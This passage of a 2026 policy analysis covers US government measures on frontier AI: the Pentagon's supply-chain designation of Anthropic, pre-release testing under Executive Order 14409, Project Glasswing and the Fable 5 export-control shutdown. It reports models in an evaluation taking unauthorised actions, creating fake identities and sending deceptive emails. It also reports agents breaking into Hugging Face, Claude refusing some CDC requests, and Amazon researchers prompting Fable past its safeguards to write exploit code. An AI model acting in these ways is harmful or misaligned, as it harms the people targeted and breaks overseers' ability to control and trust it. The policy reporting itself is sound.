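Microsoft, Google and Amazon all read the designation narrowly within days. Microsoft said its lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that it could continue with "non-defense related projects", according to Fortune (2026). Spokespeople for Google and Amazon took the same position. The Decoder's *Despite Pentagon ban, Google, AWS, and Microsoft stick with Anthropic's AI models* lists the products that kept Claude and notes that none of the three companies had issued its own public statement.

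Under the broad reading, the designation could have put Anthropic out of business. The company would have lost its main cloud providers at once, along with the cloud resale that brings in nearly half of its revenue. Replacements would have been hard to find, because the ban would have applied to any other cloud or chip company with military customers.

The providers also had a strong financial reason to find the narrow reading persuasive. In December 2022 the Pentagon gave Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle a shared cloud contract worth up to $9 billion in total. Anthropic's minimum commitment to Amazon alone, according to its autumn 2026 prospectus, is about twelve times that sum. Although the commitments may have been smaller in March, and the providers sell the military much more than this one contract covers, obeying the broad ban would still have been extremely expensive.

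Obeying the narrow ban cost the cloud providers much less. A provider lost its fees on Claude from Pentagon customers but could offer them another model on the same cloud. Lockheed Martin, which depends far more on military contracts, expected "minimal impacts" because it did not rely on any one supplier of language models.

A cloud provider can only partly enforce even the narrow ban. It can remove Claude from a Pentagon account, but an engineering firm may use one account for both an airliner and a fighter jet, and the provider's billing records won't show which project a request was for. The Pentagon therefore asked contractors to certify that they weren't using Anthropic's products. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026), contractors are not required to remove the products or provide a certificate until a Pentagon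 contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### The agreements for classified networks

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put their AI on its classified networks. Washington Technology's *Pentagon makes agreements with 7 companies to add AI to classified networks* (2026) lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. Oracle soon became the eighth company. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the agreements cover networks for secret information (Impact Level 6) and those with the highest classification, for which "Impact Level 7" is only a semi-official name.

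The companies agreed to "lawful operational use", according to The Washington Times (2026). That sounds like the condition Anthropic had refused, but outsiders can't tell whether any of the companies negotiated limits of their own. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, complained in her *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the Pentagon had released no meaningful information about safeguards in the contracts.

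All three of Anthropic's main cloud providers were on the list, although they had said publicly eight weeks earlier that they would keep selling Claude. The Pentagon evidently did not treat this as a reason to exclude them. But a court had blocked Hegseth's ban by May, so it is impossible to know whether he would otherwise have enforced it.

### Can the military rely on a supplier that sets conditions?

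The government's main argument is that a supplier must not be able to interfere in a military operation. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said that Anthropic's leaders had explained at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits, which a commander under fire can hardly be expected to do. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but that reserving control over lawful military uses creates too much uncertainty.

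In his four-page memorandum of 2 March, the main written justification for the designation, Michael also warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The evidence for this was poor. Anthropic supplies a finished model, Claude Gov, to the Pentagon or a contractor and cannot then access, change or shut it down, although the companies and officials who operate the machines can shut it down. Cloud providers and the Pentagon test each new version before using it. The government eventually backed away from its claim about a "backdoor" and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

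A model can also fail its users without outside interference, because its training may lead it to refuse a task. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with its partners to correct the problem. One incident with a different version is weak evidence about Claude Gov, but an unexpected refusal would matter far more in combat than in a laboratory. Testing reduces this risk but can't cover every situation.

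These are good reasons for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, and Anthropic never disputed its right to do so. The Pentagon argued that it also needed the designation because Claude could otherwise return inside a subcontractor's product. That is a reason to ban Claude from defence work, but not a reason for Amazon to stop renting Anthropic the computers that serve a bank or a school.

### Why two courts disagreed

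Anthropic challenged the two letters in separate courts on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that restored the situation before the two posts. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from moving to other suppliers by lawful means (Lin, 2026). In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation during the case in a ruling on 8 April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during an active conflict.

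In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael had complained in his memorandum of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March, after the Pentagon had formally declared the company a security threat, he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

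Lin also held that section 3252 concerns covert sabotage by an adversary, not a supplier openly insisting on contract terms. Hegseth had said that no milder measure would work, but nothing in the record showed that the Pentagon had considered any. After the ruling, Michael said that Anthropic was "still a designated Supply Chain Risk", as the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling* reports. He could say so because the designation under section 4713 still stood.

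The D.C. Circuit upheld that designation on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that the majority read "manipulate" in section 4713 as not requiring a bad motive. On that reading, Anthropic manipulates Claude's design when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the judges accepted the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does rather than why. They also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public statements, had prompted the designation, and that the Pentagon's procedural failures had not changed the outcome.

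The two courts drew different conclusions from some of the same evidence. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit relied partly on Claude's refusals at a government agency and on Anthropic's objection to a possible military operation. Lin had found that the CDC's problem involved no malice. She also found it undisputed that, whatever an Anthropic executive had asked about one operation, Amodei told the Pentagon the company did not object to it. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting in the D.C. Circuit, also thought that section 4713 required malicious intent.

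The majority's reading could apply well beyond Anthropic. Every major developer, including those the Pentagon chose in May, trains its models to refuse some requests. Anthropic differed from the others in its unresolved dispute over the contract, which was also part of the majority's reasoning. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling turns a law against hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor".

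More than a dozen outside groups had filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including former military service secretaries, 149 former judges, and employees of OpenAI and Google. TechNet and other trade associations whose members include the large cloud companies had also filed briefs supporting it. The court's docket lists only one brief supporting the government, by Thayer.

On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, the full court had not announced a decision, and Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* that it would probably take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit reversed rulings for the executive branch. Three cases are thin evidence for this forecast, particularly since courts grant few such requests.

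### Pressure through the companies a developer depends on

Hegseth's ban was not a very credible threat to the three largest cloud providers, at least as long as they acted alike, because the Pentagon depends on them. If it had excluded all three for dealing with Anthropic, it would have lost much of its own cloud computing and three of the eight suppliers for its classified AI. The ban had looked powerful because Anthropic also depends on a few cloud providers, and all of them want military contracts.

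Smaller companies had less protection. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration, a civilian agency. Anthropic told the court that the full restrictions could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic produced that estimate for the lawsuit, and the injunction came before anyone could test it.

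A successful ban might also have worked against the government's interest in protecting model weights. Anthropic would have had to move its models quickly to data centres with no military business, which would probably have been less secure. The government also had its own uses for the models. By April, while the Pentagon was removing Claude, the National Security Agency had reportedly begun using Anthropic's newer Mythos model, and White House officials were discussing further cooperation with Amodei.

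Anthropic could reduce its exposure by leasing more data centres itself, but it would still need chips, and Nvidia is also on the Pentagon's list of AI suppliers. Having its own data centres also does not protect a developer from orders addressed directly to it, such as the export-control order of June 2026.

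## Government testing and selected early access before release

The American government wants to examine new AI models before their release, so that vulnerable software can be fixed before anyone uses the models to attack it. No law gives the government a general right to do this, so it relies on agreements with developers and, since June 2026, on a presidential order that describes the arrangement as voluntary.

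### CAISI's agreements with five developers

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which the Trump administration later renamed CAISI. The agreements would give the institute access to each company's major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the new administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Microsoft, xAI and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory.

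Developers may give CAISI a version of a model with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*. Without the safeguards, testers can find out whether the model is able to write an attack program, whereas a refusal from the finished product would show only that it refused the prompts they tried. The version without safeguards is also closer to what someone would have after stealing the weights or finding a good way to bypass the safeguards.

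Testers don't need a copy of a model's weights to evaluate it. They can send prompts to the model where it is already hosted, which for OpenAI and Anthropic is usually a cloud provider's data centre.

Testing without safeguards can cause harm. In July 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute gave two models internet access and switched off important cyber safeguards for an evaluation. The models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models created fake identities on GitHub, where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails to people who maintain software. The institute traced the actions to a few connected behaviours and is now adding network controls and live monitoring.

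Gold reports in *Microsoft, Google and xAI will let the government test their AI models* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told her that CAISI has far fewer technical staff and much less computing power than the companies whose models it tests. The new agreements could give it more resources. Microsoft already tests its own models, but its head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, said that CAISI adds expertise in national security.

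The public learns little about the results. In late 2024 the American and British institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of a Claude model and OpenAI's o1, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the 2024 agreements did not provide for public transparency. In June 2026 the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Developers can still describe the government's findings when they release a model, though they have little reason to publicise bad ones.

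### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic decided that a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for a public release. Instead, through Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to find and repair flaws in their own software and in widely used open-source programs. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access, and Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits.

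The project was meant to give defenders a head start. If attackers would get a similar model in six months, the partners had six months to find and fix the flaws it could exploit. Finding flaws proved easier than fixing them, and almost all of those Anthropic had found with Mythos were still unpatched when it announced the project. A head start also helps only people whose software the partners examine. A hospital running an obscure scheduling program gets no benefit if nobody with access to the model examines that program.

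The three largest cloud providers were all launch partners, although each also develops competing models. There was good security reason to include them, because a flaw in the software that keeps a cloud's customers apart could expose thousands of them, and Anthropic's own weights are stored on those clouds.

Early access was also commercially useful to Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They could work with a rival's best model long before the public, see where it beat their own, and decide what to improve. They could also have used its answers as training data, which FTC staff had found at least one provider planning to do with a partner's model. Anthropic's ordinary terms forbid customers from building competing models with Claude, but the Glasswing contracts aren't public, so outsiders don't know what the providers agreed to. Nothing published about the project shows that any of them misused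 their access.

The providers also resold the preview, so participants could use it through Bedrock, Vertex AI and Foundry as well as directly from Anthropic. Each provider would know which of its customers had been approved and how heavily they used the model, and it could help enforce the restriction by blocking customers who hadn't been approved. Under Bedrock's usual design, Anthropic can't read customers' prompts, so it would depend on Amazon to notice if an approved company's employee used the model to attack someone.

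Smaller cloud providers such as Oracle and CoreWeave were not launch partners, though they may have been among the other organizations given early access. If they were not, the restricted release gave their three largest competitors a better chance to repair their clouds first.

### How Executive Order 14409 works

Mythos alarmed banks, utility companies and governments. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Most of the order concerns defending computer systems, for example through a clearinghouse for software flaws. Section 3 gave officials 60 days to set up a process for testing new models.

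The process starts with a classified benchmark. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA had to develop tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". A model that was mediocre at hacking would not be covered, even if it was unusually good at helping people design biological weapons.

The benchmark measures what a model can do, while the reporting rule in President Biden's 2023 order depended on how much computing power went into training it. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* describes capability as a sturdier basis for review. De Mooy explains that a computing threshold can miss dangerous models because developers can make a finished model much more capable with further training that uses relatively little computing power. On the other hand, a developer knows roughly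 how much computing power it will use before training starts, but it can't know a model's score on a secret test until the model exists.

A developer can ask the government whether a model in development is covered. The director of the NSA decides after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The order gives the officials consulted no veto.

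If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Some press reports, including SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026), describe the period as 30 days before public release. Under the order's wording, a developer that plans to release a model to its partners on 1 October could give the government access on 1 September. The public might get the model weeks or months later, because the order doesn't specify how long the partners' early access lasts.

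The developer and the government can then choose the trusted partners together. This is a new role for the government, since Glasswing had been Anthropic's own programme. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Another part of the order calls for giving rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities better defensive tools, including covered models where appropriate. Few of them have security teams like those of Glasswing's launch partners, so they would probably need help using a covered model.

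Section 3 ends by stating that it must not be read as authorising a mandatory licence or permit for developing or releasing AI models. It doesn't specify what happens if officials are still worried on the thirtieth day. De Mooy proposes letting developers release their models when the time runs out, unless the government cites a specific legal power to stop them. She also wants developers to receive written reasons and be able to appeal to another authority.

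The order does not mention cloud providers. Google and Microsoft could submit models as developers, and any large provider could plausibly be a trusted partner. A provider that resells a covered model would also need to know who may use it before the public release.

### GPT-5.6 and the first government-approved customers

The government began to influence releases before the new process was ready. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of customers instead of the public. It said the government had requested this and that it had told officials who the customers were. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a wider launch. According to Stratfor's *Laissez-Faire Licensing*, OpenAI said it did not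 think this kind of process should become "the long-term default".

Also on 26 June, Anthropic said the Commerce Department had cleared it to give Mythos 5 to a few approved organisations. Two weeks earlier, the department had used export controls to take Mythos 5 and a related model, Fable 5, offline. Anthropic now needed the government's permission to supply Mythos 5 to anyone, less than three months after it had chosen the first organisations to use the model's predecessor, Mythos.

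De Mooy wrote in early August that roughly 100 organisations had early access, with no published criteria for choosing them.

### The unpublished framework of August 2026

The White House finished the framework on schedule. An official confirmed on 3 August that it was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, and officials went through it with companies the next day. The Next Web reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* also lists Microsoft, Meta and Nvidia among the companies taking part. Amazon is not on that list or Nolan's, though Nolan's mentions other unnamed companies.

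Only the participating companies were to see the framework's details. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the benchmark and the threshold but not the framework, so many observers had expected to read it. An official told reporters that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished on 13 October. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from anonymous sources.

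| Subject | Executive Order 14409 | August framework, according to press reports |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed, state-of-the-art models that pose a national security risk, without clear definitions |
| Reviewers | The NSA director decides whether a model is covered | Officials from several agencies review it |
| Timing | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Up to 30 days, with a version close to launch |
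| Protection | Rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insiders and intellectual property | High-security systems, detailed access logs, limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Developer and government choose together | No public list or criteria |

If the limits on employees' access apply to the developer's own staff, as Nolan thinks likely, researchers might have to stop using their best model for a month. That would slow their work, but it would also address a weakness in reviews that cover only the public release, because companies use new models internally first. In July, an unreleased model was involved when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic, for one, uses most of its compute for work other than serving customers.

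Models with openly published weights appear to be exempt. The government would have little control over who gets such a model after publication, but it could still test it beforehand. The exemption also covers the Chinese models that most worry policymakers in Washington, though their developers would be unlikely to submit them anyway. American companies that publish weights avoid the delay but fear that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that officials and companies discussed open models at the meeting, which Nvidia staff attended.

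It is hard to tell how the government has used the framework since August. In November, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Unless the developer or the government discloses it, an outsider can't tell whether the NSA judged a released model to be covered, how long officials had it, or whether they asked for changes. De Mooy wants the government to publish at least yearly figures on how many models it has reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

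The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests themselves. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to do badly on them, and the questions might reveal how American agencies break into foreign systems. But the government can keep a test secret and still publish the rules that govern it. De Mooy cites export controls on encryption, for which the government published thresholds such as key length for decades while keeping its assessment methods classified.

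Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* gives a more relaxed defence of the secrecy around government reviews. It argues that nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe, so the government has no finished safety test to hide, and that the review mainly gives agencies early knowledge of new models, which helps with both defence and attack. This makes the secrecy easier to understand, but it also undermines any suggestion that a model is safe because it has been reviewed.

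### Who checks the NSA's decisions?

The NSA helps write the standard, and its director decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that no outside expert can catch a mistake. A benchmark could easily be wrong. It might rate a model highly for solving textbook hacking exercises, or miss a model that does poorly alone but well with the right software around it. Developers can dispute a result, but they have a stake in it and may not know how officials reached it.

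The Federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, assess the standard. These centres already have secure facilities and cleared staff. They don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on government contracts, often from the agencies whose work they would be checking. They would therefore be better at finding technical errors than at resisting government pressure. Their assessment would also take time, and under the proposal federal agencies would still make the final decision.

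The NSA has expertise that few civilian agencies can match, which is a good reason to involve it. But it also breaks into foreign computer systems, and a model that finds unknown flaws is valuable for that work. An agency that does this and also tests models may be tempted to keep a flaw for its own use when it should tell the software's maker. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the proposed FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency, whose decisions Congress and the public can question more easily, to be in charge.

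CAISI is a civilian body and already has agreements with five developers, but it would need more staff and computers to take on this work. NIST, its parent agency, has only a consulting role under section 3. The Congressional Research Service notes that the order relies on existing funds and doesn't specify what resources the benchmark will need. The Service also warns that collecting sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create a target for spies. Developers that have spent heavily on protecting their weights will want to know how well the government protects what they share.

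### Who should get a model first?

Early access helps companies defend their computers and gives them an advantage over competitors without it. A bank with Mythos can find flaws in its systems months before a bank without it. Smaller AI developers told Nolan that they feared a process designed by the government and a few dominant companies would entrench those companies. De Mooy calls the selection of partners an industrial policy without accountability, because researchers and small firms have little chance of negotiating access.

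Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to detect favouritism. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes a hypothetical case in which a president gives early access to one party's campaign but not the other's. It is still unclear whether allied governments can be trusted partners.

The government could publish its criteria for early access without naming the companies that receive it. It might reasonably keep the names secret, since a public list would show attackers which companies have the model. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that NIST publish criteria based on what an organisation does. These might, for example, cover companies that maintain widely used software, run essential services and can meet a stated level of security. The largest cloud providers would almost certainly qualify. Clear criteria could also help a smaller provider that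 secures hospitals' computers but has no contacts in the White House.

A further condition could address the conflict of interest that arose under Glasswing by requiring providers to keep a rival's unreleased model away from the teams that build their own models, while letting their security teams use it. The rival would still have to trust the provider to enforce this.

### Promises to let outsiders check the companies

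On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a one-page document with four main commitments. Each company is to monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent external auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the whole arrangement.

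The June order lets the government look at a model before release. The Accord mostly asks companies to check themselves, which Trump called "self-policing". But the Accord covers more than cyberattacks and applies while a model is still in training, so an auditor might discover a problem months before the NSA sees the finished model. The company chooses the auditor, as companies do for their financial accounts, so the auditor has some reason not to upset the client.

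Amazon and Microsoft did not sign, so only one of the three largest cloud providers made these promises. This could affect the audits because Anthropic can promise its auditor access to its own records, but the auditor would need Amazon's cooperation to check how customers use Claude on Bedrock.

The Accord has no legal force, though it says that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which creates an antitrust risk because companies that agree on safety rules might also agree to slow down together. Plaintiffs have already filed antitrust suits over an alleged plan to "pace" AI development.

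On 4 October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, who had led the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic. Ferguson's role may reassure companies that the FTC won't object to their cooperation, but it can't stop private plaintiffs from suing them. The force has 120 days, until February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force told companies to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

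At a meeting on 3 December the companies accepted deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By the end of 2026 they are to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce how they will introduce the controls. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. The dates make it easier to tell whether a company has kept its promises, but the White House announced no penalty for missing them.

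### Can a government supplier say no?

A developer can legally refuse to take part in the June order's review. De Mooy notes that an executive order can't create new powers to compel companies, so the government would have to use an existing law such as the Defense Production Act. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline. Other critics argue that, in practice, no major developer can decline.

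This second criticism comes from people who otherwise disagree about regulation. The Center for American Progress calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had argued in June that the order created an involuntary system of prior approval. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's approach.

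They point mainly to the Pentagon's ban on dealing with Anthropic, the June order against two Anthropic models, and OpenAI's agreement, two weeks after that order, to limit GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress concludes that OpenAI had learned from Anthropic's treatment. Altman's public complaint suggests that OpenAI would have preferred an open launch, but it doesn't show whether anyone threatened the company.

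A developer may be cautious even without an explicit threat. Anthropic thought the full restrictions could cost it several billion dollars in 2026, far more than its Pentagon contract was worth. A developer that saw a 5 percent chance of losing $3 billion should be willing to give up as much as $150 million to avoid the risk. A month's delay might well cost less than that, so the developer would cooperate even if it thought retaliation was unlikely.

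Companies have other reasons to take part. Just Security argues that industries often accept voluntary rules because they get something in return. A developer might learn about a dangerous flaw before its customers do, and if something went wrong later, it could say that the government had already examined the model. It could also advertise the completed review, which would especially help it sell to banks and public agencies. The largest developers helped shape the process and can afford to comply with it, which may give them an advantage over smaller ones.

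Federal contracts strengthen these incentives. WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) warned in June that developers might face pressure through procurement. All three companies that made testing agreements with CAISI on 5 May had agreed four days earlier to put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, xAI through its parent SpaceX. The timing doesn't prove that one agreement was a condition of the other. But Google and Microsoft sell the government far more than AI models, and they would risk much of that business in a serious dispute over testing.

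When the government tests a model before buying it, it acts as any customer might, and a developer that dislikes the test can sell to someone else. The government goes further when it asks a company to delay a model's release for everyone. Even a developer with no federal contracts has to consider this request, because the government can use export controls against it.

Cloud providers could make the review harder to avoid without any new law. A provider that depends on federal contracts might refuse to list an unreviewed model on its marketplace to avoid upsetting the government, its largest customer. If Amazon, Google and Microsoft all adopted this policy, Anthropic would risk its income from cloud resale, nearly half of its revenue, by refusing the review.

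## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026, ten days after President Trump signed the order on voluntary reviews of new models, the Commerce Department forced two new Anthropic models off the market. One was on sale to the general public. The department used export controls, which it had never before applied to a commercial AI model already in wide use. It acted after officials heard of a finding by Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, rents it computers, resells its models and competes with it.

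### From launch to shutdown

On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 lacked the usual restrictions on cybersecurity and biology, and went only to the vetted partners in Project Glasswing. There were roughly 50 partners, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a Mythos-class model*. Fable 5 was available to everyone, with software meant to catch risky questions and pass them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

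Anthropic had told officials about the launch several times beforehand and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). The American government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private testers had also helped test Fable's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. None of them found a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of hacking abilities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

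Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days on sale and found a way to prompt it past some of its safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and, in one case, wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

Accounts differ on how the finding reached the government. Herrera and Nolan (2026) give the fullest one in *The week that changed AI*, for which they spoke to two people familiar with Amazon. By their account, Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. On Thursday, 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call already scheduled on another subject. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every developer's frontier models.

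Axios reports instead that Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share its report, and that at least five other companies called various officials that evening and the next morning. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for its views on the model. These accounts could all be partly true, but they don't establish whether Amazon volunteered the finding or gave it because the government asked.

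The two sides also disagree about what happened on Friday, 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and offered no details of the threat. The formal order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

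Officials had other reasons to distrust Anthropic. They had approved its list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to the earlier Mythos model, but Anthropic later told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Herrera and Nolan. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. SK Telecom, which some news reports named, denied any links to China. The NSA was already pressing for emergency export controls before Fable's launch, so Amazon's finding may have affected when the government acted more than whether it would.

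### The letter and its legal basis

Lutnick's letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company privately that a certain export now needs a licence. The requirement applies at once. Ordinarily, BIS publishes changes to export rules and usually invites comments. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

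Anthropic now needed a licence before making Fable 5 or Mythos 5 available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national anywhere. The restriction on foreign nationals relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as exporting it to that person's home country. The rule covers employees on temporary visas but not permanent residents. The letter warned of civil and criminal penalties.

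The regulation cited in the letter was a poor match for an order this broad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the regulation concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The order applied worldwide, and the letter did not explain what military-intelligence use Fable might have. Lutnick also cited a better-fitting law, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

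A more basic question is whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export at all. The user receives only text, not the model's weights or code. BIS had long treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules, which is why Chinese companies could lawfully rent chips they couldn't buy. It had also said in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it.

Rozenshtein thinks the weights fit the law best, because they are the technology. But a control on the weights alone would affect only the staff who handle them, since users of a hosted model never get a copy. The government could also argue that particular answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled information. To justify banning all foreign use, it would still have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not reliably stop such answers.

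The government could also argue that access to a model's answers may transfer part of the technology through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters this by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled programmer can work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the rules on deemed exports exclude finished programs. The possibility of distillation is therefore a weak reason to treat every conversation with a model as a deemed export.

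Lawyers disagreed about how strong the government's legal position was. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". Rozenshtein found the legal framework plausible on its face but the facts unclear. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the speed of the order on the grounds that an official who believes a bypass gives foreigners dangerous abilities would sensibly stop access first and examine the technical details later. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. The controls ended a week later, which may leave the courts little reason to settle the question.

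### Why a rule about foreigners shut out Americans

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. It might know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these establishes citizenship. They wouldn't distinguish, for example, a French engineer on a temporary visa in Chicago from an American colleague in the same office.

Business customers made the problem harder. Suppose a bank has 10,000 employees, 500 of them foreign nationals, and its software uses Fable through a single connection. Anthropic sees one customer, and any request might come from one of the 500. Some requests may come from programs acting automatically for an employee. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies that such indirect use could also count as a deemed export. The know-your-customer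 (KYC) checks proposed for renters of AI chips would not have helped much, because they establish who owns the bank rather than its employees' nationalities.

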